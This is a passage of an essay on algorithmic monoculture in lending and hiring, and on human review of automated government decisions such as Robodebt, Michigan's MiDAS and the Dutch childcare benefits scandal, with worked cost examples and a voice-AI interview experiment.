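If 10,000 qualified applicants each apply to five lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 20% of them, the number refused by all five depends on whether the lenders make the same errors. If their errors are independent, about 3 applicants are refused by all five (10,000 × 0.2⁵). If all five use the same score and threshold, they refuse the same 2,000 people. Each lender's error rate is 20% in both cases, so an audit of any single lender would not reveal the difference.

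Most markets probably lie somewhere in between. Suppose 1,000 of the applicants have irregular incomes that lenders find hard to assess. Each lender wrongly refuses 80% of this group and about 13% of everyone else, so its overall rate is still 20%, and the lenders' errors are independent within each group. About 328 people are then wrongly refused by all five lenders, even though no two lenders share a model.

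| How the lenders' errors are related | Refused by all five, out of 10,000 | Chance that a second lender approves after a wrongful refusal | Value of leaving in the car loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | 80% | €700 |
| All find the same group hard to assess | 328 | 60% | €500 |
| Same score and threshold | 2,000 | 0% | −€100 |

In the middle case, the applicant's chance of approval falls with each refusal, because someone whom several lenders have refused probably belongs to the group they all misjudge. After four refusals, the fifth lender is about 20% likely to approve. Another application is then worth roughly €100, less than the €250 from asking for a review.

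Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use "algorithmic monoculture" for a state in which many decision-makers all rely on the same algorithm. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extend the term to similar systems that share components, such as training data. They measure the effect by dividing the observed share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share that independence would predict:

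*H = (share failed by all) ÷ (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)*,

where *f₁* to *fₖ* are the failure rates of the *k* decision-makers. *H* is 1 if errors are independent, about 100 in the middle row of the table and 625 in the last. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably raised *H*. Building on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, which depended on how the developers adapted it.

### Evidence from credit

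American lenders share both data and scores. According to *Credit Scores* (2024), lenders report on their loans to three credit bureaus, and other lenders most often check FICO and VantageScore scores. A wrongly recorded debt can therefore count against the applicant at more than one lender. Sharing a score is less harmful if lenders set different thresholds, because a more lenient one may still lend to the applicant, perhaps at a higher interest rate.

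A lender with its own model may also judge the same record differently. In *Credit Scores*, a machine-learning model using only the information in credit reports predicted serious late payment significantly better than a widely used score. A lender could therefore avoid some of that score's mistakes without new data, and an applicant who suspects such a mistake has reason to look for a lender that doesn't depend on the score.

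Direct evidence on switching would show how many refused applicants soon get a similar loan from another lender. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) comes close, because it follows the credit reports of both rejected and approved US mortgage applicants. For nearly all of those rejected, it could observe repayment on some other kind of loan two years later, so they had not lost all access to credit. But a credit card does not replace a mortgage, and many of them may have had the card before they applied. Credit bureaus hold the records needed to work out how many get a similar loan, and a regulator that wants to rely on competition as a remedy should ask for that figure.

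### Evidence from hiring

Many employers share a screening vendor. By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, used HireVue's algorithms, according to the 2026 study by Bommasani and colleagues. Employers that share a vendor may still use different models. Pymetrics usually trained a separate model for each client to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in Pymetrics' database. However, 42 of its models served more than one company.

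The study covers about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Among people who applied to four positions, the models recommended rejecting 10% from all four. The average rejection rate was 42%, so if the decisions were independent, about 3% would have been rejected from all four. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, compared with about 2 in 10,000 if the decisions were independent. These estimates for independent decisions are rough because some positions reject more people than others. The study's own baseline accounts for this, and it also predicted significantly fewer people being rejected everywhere than the study found.

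Leaving still worked for most people, but more slowly. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, and even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. Applicants who instead applied to a random selection of positions popular with people like them needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendations below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only put an applicant in the pool that a recruiter might look at.

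These figures count all rejections, and some applicants may have suited none of the jobs. The study compares the figures with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, whose rejections appeared independent of one another. The comparison is weaker than it seems because the experiment rarely sent an identical CV to several firms. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treated CVs as the same person if they matched on name, age group and a few other traits, a method that could have missed agreement between employers about work history.

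Language models may make decision systems agree more often, even when rival vendors supply them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The researchers also had 20 models rate real CVs and simulated a market of 20 firms, each of which picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that model rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated.

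Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, traced some of this agreement to post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions. They gave ten open models from different companies a vacancy and two applicants, and counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the models chose the other applicant more often than not. Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the increase came from greater agreement about qualifications, which is what an employer wants. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. The exclusion rate was 20.1% for applicants over 45 and 14.5% for those under 35.

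Better models do not necessarily help the people whom every model fails. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) studied nine commercial systems for recognising speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of a text. On one set of spoken digits, three systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on under 3% of the recordings, but they all failed on 13%. Cases that a system's competitors also got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed, but only 10% of its improvement when it improved. These tasks are far from lending, but if the same pattern held there, borrowers waiting for better scoring models might see little benefit.

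How much of this agreement counts as monoculture is disputed. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of monoculture can almost disappear when the analyst chooses a different baseline. If some cases are hard for any model, models will agree on them even if they share nothing, as the five lenders do in the middle row of the table. This objection matters to anyone who wants to blame a particular vendor, but it matters much less for the leaving test, because an applicant with an irregular income has the same poor chance at the next lender whatever the cause.

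### The case for one good model

A shared model may be better than the varied ones it replaces. Suppose all five lenders adopt a new score and wrongly refuse only 5% of qualified applicants. The first lender then wrongly refuses 500 people instead of 2,000, so 1,500 fewer people need to apply again. But those 500 can't get a loan from any of the five, compared with 3 people under independent lenders. If everyone keeps applying until a lender approves them or all five have refused, there are about 2,500 wrongful refusals in either case. Independent lenders spread these refusals over 2,000 people, nearly all of whom eventually get a loan, while lenders using the shared score refuse the same 500 people five times each.

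The assumption that lenders make independent errors is generous, however. When lenders all struggle with the same group, 328 people are excluded, and a shared score would exclude fewer if its rate of wrongful refusals fell below about 3.3%. Using different scores also helps unqualified applicants get loans. If each of five independent lenders wrongly approves 10% of them, 41% can borrow from at least one, compared with 10% under a shared score. Lenders who notice the losses may raise prices for everybody.

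The argument for sharing a model is stronger in hiring than in lending. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, note that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without however many models the employers use. Someone whom every employer ranks second can still miss out if each has a different favourite. Under a shared ranking, that person becomes the next firm's first choice once the top candidate is hired. Hedden and Raghavan accept that more people get through under varied models if each firm takes everyone above a fixed score, but reply that this assumes more jobs. Their reply is less convincing for lending, since a bank can usually make another loan more easily than an employer can create another job.

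Applicants gain something from a shared model too. In Peng and Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), everyone is at least as likely to get their first choice of employer as when firms use separate models, because if one firm wants an applicant, they all do. Some people are less likely to get any job, so the better system for an applicant depends on how much risk they can bear. Shared models also reduce the advantage of people with time to apply widely. In the simulations by Kim and colleagues, sending 30 applications instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to find a job when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used one language model.

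Greater accuracy at each firm doesn't guarantee better results overall. Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person, in random order, using either their own recruiter or a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the algorithm's second choice. Its own recruiter would often have had a different first choice, who would on average be better than the algorithm's second. Under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does best by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people if neither used it.

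That loss seems limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single model could combine the scores of many others. In their simulations, this combined model picked better people than the separate models did, and an ordinary shared model did worst, though they doubt that anyone would pay to collect all the data the combined model needs. But overall welfare is the wrong measure for an exit right, because a market can fill its jobs well while a particular applicant is rejected everywhere. Where a shared model is the better choice, the remedy for that applicant is a review of the decision.

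### Making it easier to leave

Data portability reduces how much of their history people lose when they leave. Article 20 of the GDPR lets people obtain the data they gave an organisation under a contract or with their consent, and have it sent to another organisation where that is technically feasible. The right doesn't cover conclusions drawn from the data, such as a score, which helps applicants who think their score is wrong. The main limit of portability is that the new lender may ignore the data.

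Portable ratings would help the driver more. With her old ratings, she would earn $800 a week as soon as the rival approved her. Over the half-year, she would make $19,200 by leaving, up from $17,200 without the ratings and more than she would make by staying. The EU's Platform Work Directive gives platform workers a right to take their ratings and reviews with them, but it doesn't oblige a rival to count them. Portability also doesn't help someone whose rating is unfair. She could leave it behind, but once most drivers bring their ratings, a platform may assume that anyone who doesn't is hiding a bad one.

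Open banking lets borrowers give a new lender access to their current account through a regulated connection. This can raise *p* for someone whose steady income does not show up in a credit report, provided that the lender uses the account data in place of the usual score rather than alongside it. As with portable ratings, borrowers are under pressure to share their data, and their payments can reveal their health or religion.

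Interoperability would go further by letting passengers on one app book drivers from another, so that a driver could change platforms without losing customers. EU law requires the largest messaging services to connect in this way, but not ride-hailing platforms. Interoperability would also need safeguards, because if connected platforms shared fraud flags as well as bookings, one mistaken flag could shut a driver out of all of them. The stored pymetrics results carry the same risk, so people should be able to decide which data moves with them.

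Using more varied models is the only one of these remedies that acts directly on shared errors. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and Creel, 2023) argues that no set of algorithms should severely limit access to opportunity. Using several models is not enough if they are nearly the same. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) reports one comparison in which only a quarter of people could be selected. Similarly accurate models that differed only in the order of their training data all rejected the same 29% of qualified people, while models that used different information about people all rejected the same 10%.

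*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains why training several models on one dataset has limits. Retraining can correct an error that comes from random choices made during training, and under certain conditions the chance that every model fails someone shrinks exponentially as models are added. But retraining does not help if the dataset contains nobody like an applicant. If 1 in 1,000 qualified borrowers belongs to some group, a random sample of 1,000 qualified borrowers has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and a sample of 5,000 has a chance below 1%. Lenders have far more records than that, but they mostly learn about repayment from people they approved, so a group they have always refused can be missing from even a very large dataset.

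A single lender has little reason to pay for variety, because most of the benefit goes to people who borrow from its competitors. A regulator could at least measure the problem by collecting decisions from several lenders and calculating *H*, which no lender can do from its own files.

Rules against penalising people who leave are easier to write. Lawmakers can forbid contracts that stop drivers from working for a rival, and can require lenders to offer a preliminary credit check that other lenders cannot see. A ban on exclusivity would still permit the $150 bonus for 60 trips, which also discourages drivers from working for a rival. Banning these bonuses would cost drivers money, so a better rule might require platforms to pay the bonus in proportion to the trips completed. A driver who gave a third of her trips to a competitor would then lose $50 instead of the whole bonus.

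## Providing an exit when the state is the only provider

Portable ratings, open banking and more varied models only help people who have somewhere else to go. A benefit claimant who leaves loses the money. Someone the agency accuses of fraud or asks to repay money can't leave, because the debt remains after they stop claiming and the state can take it from their wages, tax refund or bank account. The only exit from the AI system is to a human in the agency who can deal with the case.

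People drop out of benefit systems, but these departures are hard to see. France's social affairs ministry estimated that 34% of households eligible for the country's minimum income benefit did not claim it in an average quarter of 2018. Some may not have heard of the benefit, or may have expected to find work soon. Others may have given up on the forms or feared having to pay the money back. An agency that sees claims fall after it automates a step can't assume that fewer people need the benefit.

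### Robodebt

Australia's welfare programme, Centrelink, pays benefits based on a person's income each fortnight. The tax office often had only one income figure for a whole period of employment. Between July 2015 and November 2019, under what became known as Robodebt, the government divided that figure equally between the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. The Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) calls this "income averaging".

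Suppose a claimant earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year (the figures here are invented). For the other half she earns nothing and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. She reports everything correctly. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, so she seems to have earned A$1,000 in each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, she seems entitled to only A$50 a fortnight while on the benefit. The system calculates a debt of 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

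The department already matched tax and benefit records before it introduced the online system. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by Australia's acting ombudsman, describes the earlier process, which found about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Compliance officers investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk and could require employers to supply pay records. The online system, which the department rolled out fully from September 2016, left that work to claimants and sent the letters automatically. The department planned 783,000 interventions for 2016–17.

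A claimant who received a letter had to enter earnings for each fortnight, sometimes from several years before, and the system filled any gaps with the average. The first letters did not include the number of the compliance helpline. The Royal Commission reported that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts in this phase, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

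People could appeal to a tribunal, and some won. The tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, but the government kept using it, even though it also had legal advice that this was unlawful. Each successful appeal got one person out but left the calculation in place for everyone else. Glenn's report didn't stop the scheme either. It criticised the letters and the website but accepted that the debts were accurate on the information the department had. It missed the main fault, which was that an average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The scheme ended in November 2019, the same month that a Federal Court order in a test case treated such debts as having no proper basis.

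The Federal Court puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, asserted against about 433,000 people, about 381,000 of whom paid a total of about A$751 million. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) cites the Royal Commission for different figures: 526,000 people and A$1.751 billion.

The government refunded or cancelled the debts and paid a further A$112 million under a 2021 settlement. Documents that the Royal Commission later made public supported a new allegation that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or recklessly ignored the possibility. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement, with up to A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people registered for a share (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*). After A$35 million goes to the company that funded the litigation, the average payment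 will be at most about A$3,500. People can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment of their losses. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected start of individually assessed payments, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency used a similar shortcut to accuse people of fraud. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes it in *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, from a case former claimants brought. From October 2013, the agency's MiDAS software compared benefit payments with employers' quarterly wage reports. If an employer didn't break wages down by week, MiDAS spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and then lost the job would seem to have earned $500 every week, including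 the eight weeks they claimed benefits.

MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, in some cases to people who had stopped claiming years before. Claimants who had chosen paperless contact got an email telling them to check their online account, with no mention of fraud. They had ten days to reply, while people who used the post had 14. Claimants who did not reply were found to have committed intentional fraud, as were those who denied giving false information on purpose but ticked "I needed the money" as their reason for believing they were entitled to benefits.

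For overpayments of $500 or more, the penalty was four times the amount. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the plaintiffs, received a demand for $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. She alleged that she had not known of the accusation, though the court noted that someone had opened her online account 22 times in the year before the decision. Claimants had 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge, and many learned of the finding only after the deadline. MiDAS then issued requests to seize their tax refunds, and if the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took part of their wages.

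Claimants sued in April 2015, and the agency switched off automatic fraud decisions that August. In a 2017 settlement it agreed to review past cases, and its examiners overturned every fraud finding based on a failure to reply. An initial review of more than 50,000 cases found 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017).

Compensation reached far fewer people. The state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a case about property it had seized without due process, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022). The state acknowledged that the system had accused about 40,000 people, but the settlement covered only seizures on or after 9 March 2015, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. About 3,200 people had joined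 when a judge gave final approval in January 2024, Bridge Michigan reported, which is an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. In Cahoo's own case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled for two agency supervisors because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a breach of clearly established law.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk model to score applications, and staff examined those with the highest scores. The model took into account whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, a practice the country's data protection authority later found discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff examining these applications were not told why the scores were high.

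The worst harm came after selection. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A parent who received €10,000 but could document only €1,500 of a required €2,000 contribution might have to repay all €10,000. The authority labelled many parents as acting with intent or gross negligence and refused them payment plans. It also stopped payments to entire groups. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised its treatment of 232 families who had used the same childminding agency and lost their allowance before anyone had established that they had done anything wrong.

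Parents could object and appeal, but until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing rule. Persistent parents, a lawyer, journalists and a few members of parliament brought the scandal to light. A parliamentary committee called it an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Nearly 70,000 parents applied for redress, and by 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Each victim is entitled to at least €30,000, so the minimum payments total over €1.2 billion.

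### How much of the harm came from automation

One way to separate the effects of automation from those of policy is to look at cases where staff applied the same rules by hand. In Australia, from July 2015, before the online system existed, the department had staff apply the new approach manually to 100,000 discrepancies. Debts based on averaging were unlawful whether staff or the online system calculated them.

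| Case | Harm from the policy | What automation added |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Treating an average as proof, and leaving claimants to find old payslips | About 39 times as many planned interventions a year as under the old process |
| MiDAS | Fourfold penalties, and treating silence as intent to defraud | Findings of intent by software that had no means of assessing it, followed by automatic collection |
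| Dutch childcare benefits | Reclaiming a full year's allowance over a partial shortfall | Discriminatory selection of the parents whom staff examined |

In Michigan, the policy and the software are harder to separate because removing human judgment was part of the policy. After the 2008 recession, the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). A contractor recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture" in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh, though that hesitation may have been claimants' best safeguard.

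After completing its review, the agency reported in 2017 that 85% of about 40,000 fraud findings made by software alone were wrong, compared with 44% of about 23,000 in which staff had some part. Staff probably prevented some errors, but the comparison is rough. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, and the boundary between them is doubtful, since the agency elsewhere estimated that only about 14.8% of its findings were potentially automatic. Even 44% is a terrible error rate, and staff who decided cases themselves used the same logic trees as the software.

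A human exit would therefore have helped some of these people more than others. A phone call before the fraud finding could have cleared many of the Michigan claimants who never replied. Australian officers would have needed permission to reject the averaged income figure, and Dutch officers would have needed a different rule to apply. Carney concludes that Australia's reforms since Robodebt have restored adequate ways to correct individual decisions but neglect harm to whole groups. An agency that loses several appeals on the same point should have to suspend the calculation for everyone.

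### The American attempt at an opt-out

In October 2022 the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles. The last one, on human alternatives and fallback, said people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human "where appropriate", and to reach a person quickly when a system fails or they want to contest its result. As one example of what could go wrong, the Blueprint cited software for detecting unemployment fraud that cost people wages and tax refunds before they could explain themselves to anyone.

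The Office of Management and Budget, which directs how federal agencies carry out the president's policies, turned much of this into instructions in March 2024. Its memo M-24-10 applied to AI that affected people's rights, including their access to public benefits. Where practicable, agencies had to give people a convenient and prominent way to opt out of the AI in favor of a human. They also had to have a human consider the case when someone wanted to contest a harmful result. Agencies could waive the opt-out if the human alternative would be less fair or would cause them undue hardship, and they did not have to offer it for AI used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud.

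The fraud exception makes sense for detection, but it would have removed the opt-out in a case like MiDAS. The separate duty to provide human consideration matters more in such a case, but it depends on someone contesting the result, and people can't contest a result they haven't heard about.

Agencies had until December 2024 to comply. In April 2025, under President Trump, the budget office replaced the memo with M-25-21, so the opt-out duty was in force for about four months, too short a time to show whether it worked. The new memo covers "high-impact" AI and requires timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate, but not an opt-out. The change makes a modest practical difference to a claimant who has already lost a payment. People who know beforehand that a system will misread their circumstances lose more. Both memos bind only federal agencies, so neither would have applied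 directly to Michigan's.

### Paying people while they wait

The agency should normally keep paying an existing benefit until a human has reviewed the decision to stop it, because a claimant can't live on back payments that may arrive years later. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state ended welfare payments to people in need. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing, after weighing the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the burden on the government.

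The same considerations fit into a simple inequality. Let *q* be the chance that stopping the benefit is wrong, *r* the share of any overpayment that the agency later gets back, and *h* the harm, in euros, that a claimant suffers for each euro that arrives late. Continuing to pay is worthwhile if

*q × h > (1 − q) × (1 − r)*.

Suppose an agency proposes to stop 1,000 benefits of €200 a week, a fifth of them wrongly, and reviews take six weeks. If it keeps paying everyone during the reviews, €960,000 goes to people who aren't entitled to it. If the agency recovers half of that, it loses €480,000, or €2,400 for each of the 200 people who would otherwise have gone without €1,200 while they waited. Continuing to pay is worth it if each euro paid late would cause more than €2 of harm, which is plausible when people need the money for rent. If only 5% of the decisions were wrong, each late euro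 would have to cause more than €9.50 of harm. Reviewing cases in three weeks would halve the agency's loss in either example.

Continued payment also carries a risk for claimants, who may have to repay the money if they lose. Under Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, people who ask for a hearing before their coverage ends can keep it until the decision, but the state may recover the cost if they lose. An agency should explain this risk and let people decline continued payment. New applicants have no payment to continue, so they need a quick decision or an emergency advance.

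### A human before recovery

The argument for waiting is stronger when the agency is trying to recover money, because a delay costs the state some interest and some bad debt, while a mistaken seizure can leave someone unable to buy food. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency not start or continue recovery while a person disputes a debt, unless a law expressly allows it.

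Separately from MiDAS's fraud findings, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency tried during the pandemic to collect overpayments from people whose appeals were still open, because its software could not distinguish those cases from final ones, according to the Michigan League for Public Policy, an advocacy group. The agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025) describes the resulting $55 million settlement, which affects more than 23,000 people. The agency must now wait to collect until people have exhausted their appeals and had a chance to request a waiver.

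A pause can do harm too if the agency manages it badly. While a court order stopped collection, overpayment notices disappeared from people's online accounts, and many people thought they no longer owed anything. In September 2025 the agency wrote to more than 350,000 people to say that collection would resume. The League reports that some of them had won their appeals years earlier. The agency also had no form for two of the three grounds for a waiver, and told staff they could not review requests on those two grounds until the new computer system arrived.

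People who never receive a debt letter will not know to appeal, so a human should check every contested or unanswered case before debt recovery starts, and try to reach the person by another means. If each check in Robodebt had taken three hours at A$60 an hour, it would have cost A$180, compared with an average asserted debt of about A$4,070 per person. Checking all 783,000 planned cases would have cost about A$141 million and taken 400 officers nearly three and a half years. The two Robodebt settlements provide for up to A$660 million, not counting refunds.

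The department would not need to check every case so thoroughly. If someone agrees with the figures and supplies payslips, an officer has little to do. An agency that can't check the rest should pursue fewer debts, as Centrelink did when it investigated only the riskiest 20,000 or so discrepancies a year. It could start with the largest and best documented. Some real overpayments would go uncollected. Moving caseworkers from new claims to debt checks would be worse, since it would make people wait for money they need now.

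### A route that works without the internet

A right to deal with a human does little for someone who can request it only through a website they can't use. An Australian Senate inquiry heard about letters that never arrived, trouble getting through by phone, confusing portals and a lack of translated material. The Royal Commission recommended offering online, phone and in-person contact, with more face-to-face help for vulnerable people.

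Some European laws let individuals choose a non-digital route, while others require public bodies to offer one. In Spain, a 2015 law lets individuals choose at any time whether to deal with public bodies electronically, although regulations can require particular groups to use electronic channels. In 2023 the Spanish Supreme Court struck down a general requirement to file income tax returns online. Rules that the Brussels region adopted in 2024 require public bodies to keep a counter, a phone service and contact by post, unless this would be a disproportionate burden.

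France allows more compulsion. Its highest administrative court held in 2022 that the state may require online applications for residence permits, but must help people who struggle and provide another route for those who still can't apply. In Denmark, official letters go to a digital mailbox by default, and people who can't use it may request an exemption. The Danish system is probably cheaper, but it requires people who may already have trouble with official procedures to go through another one to get the exemption. For notices that stop a payment or demand money, an agency should follow up by post or phone if nobody opens the digital version.

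These rights concern how people communicate with the state, so they don't guarantee a human decision. Michigan claimants could answer the fraud questionnaire by post, but staff then entered their answers into MiDAS, which applied the same logic trees. A counter clerk or phone adviser needs to be able to pause a case and pass it to someone with the power to decide it. The state doesn't need to run two complete systems to allow this, since staff can enter undisputed information into the same software everyone else uses.

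Michigan launched its replacement system, MiUI, on 9 November 2026. Officials want to automate routine steps so that staff have more time for complex claims (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*). The changeover also retired MARVIN, the automated phone line that claimants could use to confirm their eligibility (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon*). In 2025 the agency said that MiUI would also automate protests and appeals. Software can usefully record an appeal and halt collection, but if it also decided the protest, a claimant might have to go to an administrative law judge to reach a human.

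## Choosing between a human from the start and a human after refusal

An organisation that provides a human also has to decide when to involve them. It can let everyone opt out beforehand, let people opt out if they give a good reason, review refusals on request, or have both a human and a machine assess each case. An opt-out for everyone can cost more than a review, correct fewer errors, and count against the people who use it, even though it sounds the most generous.

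### Four designs

If everyone can opt out, the organisation has to staff a second route without knowing how many people will take it, and every extra request lengthens the queue. The people who opt out dislike the idea of a system deciding, whether or not it would misjudge them. The human can correct the record, consider information missing from it and disagree with the score.

An opt-out on stated grounds reserves human decisions for people who can say why the system might misjudge them. A job applicant might have a stammer that a voice system can't follow, or a borrower might have foreign income that the credit model has no field for. Someone has to check the grounds, but the queue for a human decision is shorter. However, people need to know enough about the system to foresee the problem, and may have to reveal a disability. The opt-out also doesn't help people who don't know that their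 record contains an error.

When people can ask for human review after a refusal, they don't have to judge in advance whether they will need it, and the review delays only those who ask for it. A reviewer can correct the same mistakes that a human deciding from the start could have avoided, provided that it isn't too late to undo the refusal.

In a mixed process, nobody has to ask for a human. An agency might send every proposed refusal to a caseworker before it takes effect, which delays only those cases. An employer might instead have software collect information for a recruiter who decides every case. Collecting information this way can shift some of the work to applicants. In the hiring experiments in *Better Together* (2025), recruiters received a report on an AI interview alongside the résumé. The interview took applicants 30 to 40 minutes, and only about a quarter of those invited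 completed it.

An example with mostly invented figures shows how the costs compare. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans. The system refuses 3,000 of them, 600 wrongly, and everyone it approves qualifies. A human would approve 70% of the applicants the system wrongly refuses, but would also approve 10% of those it correctly refuses and refuse 5% of those it approves. A human decision costs €20. A review costs €30 because the reviewer also has to hear the applicant.

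If everyone may opt out, 22% do, the same share that chose a human in the experiment described below. If people need grounds to opt out, 800 apply, and the lender spends €5 checking each request and accepts 500. Of those 500 people, the system would have wrongly refused 150, correctly refused 110 and approved 240. If the lender offers reviews after refusal, 40% of the wrongly refused and 15% of the correctly refused ask for one. In the mixed process, a human checks every refusal the system proposes.

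| Design | Cases a human handles | Cost | Wrongful refusals prevented or reversed | New wrongful refusals | Wrongful approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out for everyone | 2,200 | €44,000 | 92 | 77 | 53 |
| Opt-out on stated grounds | 500 | €14,000 | 105 | 12 | 11 |
| Review after refusal | 600 | €18,000 | 168 | 0 | 36 |
| Human check of every proposed refusal | 3,000 | €60,000 | 420 | 0 | 240 |

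The general opt-out does badly because 70% of the human decisions concern people the system would have approved, and the new mistakes nearly cancel out the corrections. Reviews can't create wrongful refusals because they only cover people already refused. The opt-out on stated grounds does well only if the right people qualify. If the 500 were no different from other applicants, it would prevent 21 wrongful refusals and add about 18. Checking every proposed refusal corrects the most errors and helps people who would never have asked for a review, but a lender may object more to the 240 bad loans than to the €60,000.

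### The voice-interview experiment

The best evidence on what people choose comes from recruitment in the Philippines. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff for large American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, the company received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter. The remaining 13,396 could choose between the two.

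Human and AI interviewers followed the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. The voice agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human would make the hiring decision. After the interview, applicants took a language and analytical test. In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test scores before deciding whether to make an offer.

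Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of the applicants assigned to the AI and 8.70% of those assigned to a human, a relative difference of 12%. The share of applicants who started the job and stayed at least a month was also higher in the AI group, at 5.42% compared with 4.62%. A later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), reports that the productivity of the people hired did not decline. The AI interviews may have led to more offers partly because they were more thorough. Half covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human interviews.

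In 5% of the AI interviews, the applicant was unwilling to continue with an AI, and in 7% the system failed. These shares are approximate because a language model classified the transcripts. Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job* gives 3.2% and 8%. The 12% rise already accounts for these cases because it compares everyone assigned to each interviewer.

Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% chose the AI. The share was 82% among people who applied remotely and 69% among those who came to a recruitment centre. The way the company asked may explain part of the difference. Recruiters asked applicants at the centres, while remote applicants who didn't respond to the invitation in time got a call from the voice agent, which explained how it worked and asked them to choose.

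Convenience probably mattered too, because the AI agent was available at any hour. Among remote applicants who started a job, the median wait for an interview was about 8 hours with the AI and 12 with a human. But recruiters took a median of 6.7 days to make an offer after an AI interview, and 2.6 days after one they held themselves. The whole process took a median of 22 days with the AI and 19 with a human, so applicants who chose the AI to save time may have waited longer overall.

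The main limit of the experiment is that a human made every hiring decision. The 78% were choosing who would question them, knowing that a person would judge them either way, so their choice is compatible with the survey experiment in which American job seekers strongly preferred a human to decide. The rise in offers also doesn't show that software can make good hiring decisions. None of the 40 works coded for the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) established that a system could safely make the final hiring decision. A field experiment on automated hiring decisions was still in its design phase in January 2026, according to Jabarian's list of work in progress.

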